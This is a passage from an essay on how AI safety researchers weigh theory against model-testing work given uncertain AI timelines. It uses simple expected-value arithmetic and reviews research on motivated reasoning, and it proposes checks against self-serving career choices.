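The range for early AI runs from Ord's forecast to the top of the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues. The range for *L* comes from the earlier estimates of how fast the field is growing, and the range for *F* is a guess. Every reversal point is well inside its range. At the extremes, testing could be worth more than eight times as much as theory, or theory could be worth 26 times as much as testing.

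The researcher could also reverse the answer with three much smaller changes. If the chance of early AI falls from 50% to 46%, *F* rises from 2 to 2.3 and *L* falls from 3 to 2.6, theory comes out slightly ahead. A colleague would find it hard to object to any one of these. With the most favourable values of *F* and *L*, theory comes out ahead unless early AI is more than 74% likely, so a researcher determined to do theory can justify it under every forecast in the table.

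What a researcher chooses to read can also change their forecast. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* covers the rapid growth in AI companies' revenue and a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI, but also AI's struggles to run a business and four reasons why long timelines are still possible. A theorist could remember the struggles and the reasons for long timelines, and a company researcher the revenue and the breakthrough, without either believing anything false.

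Ord warns that uncertainty about timelines is no excuse to believe whichever one you want. He imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as if it won't erupt, because the experts consider that credible too. Ord was worried about government ministers, but a researcher can make the same mistake. Someone can choose theory to prepare for late AI without expecting AI to come late. If they thought early AI was 50% likely before they chose, they should still think so afterwards, unless they have learned something new about AI.

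### What experiments on motivated reasoning found

Psychologists call this kind of shading *motivated reasoning*. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed the experiments and argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memories for facts and rules that support it, without noticing that they would have found different ones if they had wanted a different answer. For example, people who want to believe they will do well academically may recall more of their successes than their failures, and invent theories about why their personality suits them to study. A researcher judging their own fit for theory could easily do the same.

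In an experiment that Kunda published in 1987, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the risks as serious. Men's consumption made no such difference. In a later experiment, some people read about a study that found caffeine made a disease worse, and others about one that found it slowed the disease. Heavy consumers in the first group and light consumers in the second had a reason to doubt the study, and they listed fewer strengths in its methods. They still recognised which parts were stronger than others, which fits Kunda's prediction that such bias has limits.

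One objection is that people who want different things often start with different beliefs. Heavy coffee drinkers, for example, may already have had reasons to think coffee was safe. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (Herd, 2026) describes a 2025 proof by Little that if an experimenter hasn't measured people's starting beliefs, any pattern that looks like motivated reasoning could also come from an unbiased person with different starting beliefs. Similarly, an alignment theorist may like theory because they had already concluded that AI would come late.

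Herd, who studied bias as a neuroscientist before moving to alignment, also describes several experiments that get around this problem:

| Experiment | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Dawson and colleagues, 2002 | Told some people that a rule they were testing, if true, meant they might die early | About 50% looked for evidence against it correctly, compared with about 15% of other people |
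| Celniker and Ditto, 2024 | Measured people's beliefs and preferences separately, then asked them to rate the methods of scientific studies | People gave lower ratings when they disliked the results than when they didn't know them |
| Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski, 2026 | Assigned people to national "teams" at random, using a fake personality test | Small but statistically clear bias, despite the trivial motive |

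The first result was that people reasoned much better when they wanted the rule to be false, so a theorist who wants a good check on their plan could give it to someone who would be pleased to find a mistake.

Some of the older evidence has failed to replicate. Kunda drew partly on research into cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *When replication fails*, discuss a failed attempt to repeat an experiment from that field. Another well-known claim was that people who are good with numbers are more biased because they use that skill to defend what they already believe. Researchers have retested this, for example in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), and Herd reports that the effect has not replicated. But he adds that intelligence and expertise don't usually reduce bias either.

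Herd estimates that people typically rate evidence 8% to 16% higher when they like its conclusion. If the invented researcher skewed three guesses against testing by 12% each, with the chance of early AI expressed as odds, the errors would multiply to 1.40 and nearly erase testing's 1.5-fold lead. At 15% each, they would multiply to 1.52 and reverse it. Biases of this size can change the choice between two close options, but they couldn't make up for a tenfold difference.

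The true bias in a career choice could be larger or smaller. Most of the experiments used students or online volunteers on short tasks, whereas a researcher may think about a career for months, with more time to notice mistakes but also to make more of them in the same direction. Herd roughly estimates that biases in choosing, judging and remembering evidence, together with the influence of colleagues, would lead a typical careful scientist to be 69% confident in a belief when 50% is justified. He stresses that several of his inputs are guesses.

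Intuition probably won't correct the problem. Herd cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that experts develop reliable intuitions only when their field has stable patterns and they get plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players have all of this, but a researcher deciding whether to prepare for early or late AI may do so two or three times in a career and never find out whether the choice was right.

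### When better fit is a good enough reason

The best reply to the worry is that people should often do the work they prefer, because they will be better at it. Ord says it is "not uncommon" for someone's best option to be several times better than their second best. This is partly why he thinks many slow projects remain worthwhile after people allow for timelines. If researchers had to distrust every option that attracted them, many would end up doing work they are bad at.

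But a large advantage in fit doesn't always outweigh a loss of leverage. Suppose someone is three times as productive in theory (*F* = 3), but each unit of useful work does five times as much good if AI comes early (*L* = 5). Theory is the better choice only if the chance of early AI is below *F* ÷ (*F* + *L*), which is 37.5% here. The last column of the table shows what happens if the person has overestimated their fit and is only 1.5 times as productive.

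| Chance of early AI | Theory ÷ testing, threefold fit | Theory ÷ testing, 1.5-fold fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 35% | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 65% | 0.3 | 0.2 |

At 10% or 20%, theory wins even if the person has overestimated their fit by a factor of two. At 50% or more, it loses even if they haven't. The accuracy of the fit estimate therefore matters most for people who put the chance of early AI between about 23% and 37%. (If the fivefold loss already includes the probabilities, a threefold gain never makes up for it.)

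Ord's remark is about the true value of people's options, but people see only their own estimates. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be half or double the true value. Half the time, one option will look four times as good as the other. People who choose the better-looking option will then often mistake an estimation error for an excellent fit.

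Personal fit here means how productive someone would be. Liking the work can raise productivity, because people may try harder and are less likely to quit. A researcher who does five units of testing a year but quits after one year achieves less than one who does three units of theory a year for three years. But liking the work can also lead someone to overestimate their productivity.

Studies of ordinary jobs suggest that interest is a weak guide to performance. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2011), in *Are You Interested?*, pooled earlier research and estimated that vocational interests had a correlation of 0.14 with job performance and 0.26 with performance in training. If interest and performance both follow a bell curve, the more interested of two people performs better about 54% of the time on the job and 58% of the time in training. Nye, Su and colleagues (2012), in *Vocational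 Interests and Performance*, found a stronger relationship when they measured how well people's interests matched their particular job or course.

These studies compare different people, but a researcher has to compare how well they themselves would do in each field. Interest could matter more in that comparison, and perhaps more in research, where nobody supervises the work closely. Even so, a correlation this low gives little support for inferring a threefold advantage from enthusiasm alone. Better evidence would be a finished proof, an error the researcher found in a published argument, or a mentor's opinion of their work in both fields.

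Many newcomers have none of this. In *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*, someone with "little evidence for what I might be good at" lists mathematics, policy analysis and machine learning engineering as things they could probably learn. They speak Chinese, which might help with international coordination, but otherwise they use timelines to narrow the choice. For such a person, *F* is close to 1 because they lack evidence, and spending a few months trying each kind of work would be more useful than a better forecast.

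### Urgent work can be just as convenient

Short-timeline work also has attractions, which can include a company salary, famous colleagues and the feeling of helping in an emergency. Someone who wants those things can use the same three guesses to reach the opposite answer, by reading only the fastest forecasts, assuming they would be poor at theory and choosing a high value for *L*. The forecasts may not be neutral, either. *Career decisions if you take AGI seriously* points out that the leaders of AI companies see internal tests that outsiders don't, but also have incentives from competition, fundraising and recruitment.

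In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) describes this bias from his own experience. He worked on safety at DeepMind and later joined OpenAI, and he says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined. He argues that people can easily invent reasons why almost any project helps, because the future could go in many ways and they can concentrate on the versions that suit them.

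Ngo's main example is the argument about *overhangs*. An overhang is a stock of unused resources, such as computer chips, that could later produce a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Some safety researchers argued that progress now would use up the stock and make later progress slower and safer. Ngo says people applied this argument to whichever part of AI development they wanted to speed up, and assumed that something else would hold progress back later. They used it to defend faster work on algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness, until few possible limits on later progress remained.

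Ngo is more reliable on his own motives than on other people's, because a bad argument can come from an honest mistake. Some of the researchers he criticises have also published defences of their work. Still, his account shows that people can use safety arguments to justify prestigious work as easily as theorists can use long timelines to justify theory.

Turning such work down can make it harder for a research group to keep staff and get funding. Jan, a commenter on Ngo's post, said this happened to his group after early 2023, when they discussed several promising ways to make language models more capable but decided not to publish or pursue the ideas and continued with theory. He thinks people get almost no credit for harmful things they chose not to do. He also expects most people's beliefs to shift gradually until the rewarding option seems harmless, with cleverer people finding cleverer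 justifications. Another commenter replied that anyone who takes the danger seriously should find it easy to refuse the money, since they don't want to die.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch raises a similar worry in *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers* (2018). He objects to telling people who care about safety to take jobs making AI more capable. He fears they will feel pressure to pretend, to themselves or others, that their work is "relevant to safety". Companies could then fill up with concerned people who do little about their concerns, while everyone else thinks the problem is being handled.

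Critch compares them to environmentalists who say they are working on climate change while studying the roots of an arbitrary species of tree. When he asks how the research will help, they say that it might help with one thing, which might help with another, or that it isn't their job to defend its relevance. He contrasts them with scientists who have roughly estimated their chance of soon discovering a bacterium that could safely remove carbon from the air. The estimate may be wrong, but other people can examine and dispute its assumptions.

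Critch's concern applies to theorists as well. If ten people say they are preparing for late AI, but six of them are working on a mathematical problem just because they enjoy it, a funder who counts all ten will underestimate how badly the area needs people. Critch doesn't object to funding curiosity-driven research, as long as everyone calls it intellectual freedom. He also tells new researchers to study whatever helps them understand safety, and not to claim that their early results help anyone else. A student who likes theory can therefore honestly spend two years on it and wait to judge its impact until they have the skill to do so.

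Even someone trying to be honest can find relevance hard to judge. A commenter on Critch's advice gave the example of teaching AI systems to learn from less data, which sounds like ordinary capabilities research but might also make it easier to teach AI what people value. The commenter could think of arguments on both sides.

### Safeguards and their weaknesses

A researcher can write down in advance what evidence would make them switch. Someone with an *F* of 4 and an *L* of 3 should move from theory to testing when the chance of early AI passes 57%. They could name two published forecasts, choose a date to check them, and promise to switch if the average is above 57%. Ngo suggests making such commitments public, so that people have to either admit that events proved them wrong or announce that their reasons have changed.

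The researcher can still avoid switching by choosing forecasters who never predict early AI, or a test so vague that nothing could meet it. Ord expects the uncertainty about timelines to last until transformative AI is almost here, so waiting for certainty would also put off the switch. The rule also has to leave time to retrain. A theorist who needs a year to become useful at testing should switch well before AI is a year away. No one seems to have tested whether switching rules improve researchers' choices of project.

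Asking other people to estimate *F* and *L* removes the researcher's stake in the answer. It works best if they don't know which option the researcher prefers, just as Celniker and Ditto compared biased ratings with those of people who hadn't seen the results. If a theorist guesses an *F* of 3 and three outsiders guess 1, 1.5 and 2, the theorist might use the outsiders' median of 1.5. With an *L* of 3, theory would be the right choice only if early AI were less than 33% likely, instead of the 50% implied by the theorist's guess.

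Outsiders have biases too. A theorist's friends probably like theory, and a company manager may favor testing because the company needs more testers. Researchers may also choose judges who share their views, since people tend to think that those who agree with them are the real experts. And an outsider may know little about how the researcher works, which is the main thing the researcher needs to find out.

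Experiments support one part of this safeguard. Kunda describes studies in which people who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, and were less influenced by irrelevant starting numbers. In the studies that varied the timing, this worked when people were told before they saw the evidence, but not when they were told afterwards, just before making their judgment. A researcher should therefore arrange the review before making the estimates, because a reviewer who arrives later may only hear a well-prepared defence. In another study, however, expecting to justify a judgment led people to give more weight to useless information.

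A third check is to ask whether you would give the same advice to someone with your skills, record and forecast but the opposite tastes. Take a theorist with an imaginary twin who loves testing and finds theory dull. If the theorist would send the twin to a testing team, the theorist's own choice depends on taste. This might be reasonable, since the twin would probably work harder at testing. But the theorist then has to estimate how much of the difference in output comes from taste. If taste accounts for 20% of it, taste can't justify an *F* of 3.

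Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested a similar question in *Considering the Opposite*. People with strong views on capital punishment read studies of whether it deters murder. Some were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This reduced their bias, but telling others to be fair and unbiased did not. Because the experiment tested how people judge evidence, it more directly supports using the question to read forecasts than to choose a career.

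As a related check, Ngo recommends choosing as if many other people would make the same choice. Taken literally, this conflicts with dividing the work, because if everyone chose theory, nobody would test current models. A researcher can avoid the conflict by imagining that everyone follows the same rule but that people with different abilities reach different answers. Ngo expects his check to favour research that rewards deep investigation, which is also the kind he wants to promote, so someone who prefers urgent work might suspect that he chose the check for that reason.

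Long projects also need milestones, or a theorist could work for ten years on an idea without learning that it was bad. In the first year, for example, they might aim to define safety in a way that rules out three known kinds of failure. In the second, they could show that the definition works in a simple case or explain why it can't. Papers would be poor milestones because they would bring back the pressure to publish quickly that the long project was meant to avoid.

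Strict milestones can end good projects along with bad ones. Suppose a promising project passes each yearly review 80% of the time, and a hopeless one passes 40%.

| Rule | Promising projects that survive three reviews | Hopeless projects that survive three reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after one failure | 51% | 6% |
| Stop after two failures | 90% | 35% |

The first rule loses half the promising projects, and the second keeps a third of the hopeless ones. Theorists are rare, so a funder should probably prefer the second rule, at least for the first few years. The study of long, lenient funding in biomedicine also supports patience with slow projects, but it did not test milestones.

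Herd recommends other habits, such as building the strongest case for the opposing view and noticing which arguments feel unpleasant to read. He calls his suggestions speculative. He also notes that people often stop thinking once they reach a comfortable conclusion, so the researcher could decide beforehand how long to spend on each option.

All these checks take time, and a handful of the people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) thought the field already spends too much time on theories of impact, meaning explanations of how research will end up doing good. Two weeks of checking a year takes about 4% of a researcher's working time, which is worthwhile if it prevents them from spending more than about one year in 12 on a project half as good as the alternative. Someone whose top option is best under every plausible guess needs only an afternoon to check. If two options still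 look about equal after an honest check, the researcher can choose the one they like, since they can expect to lose little.
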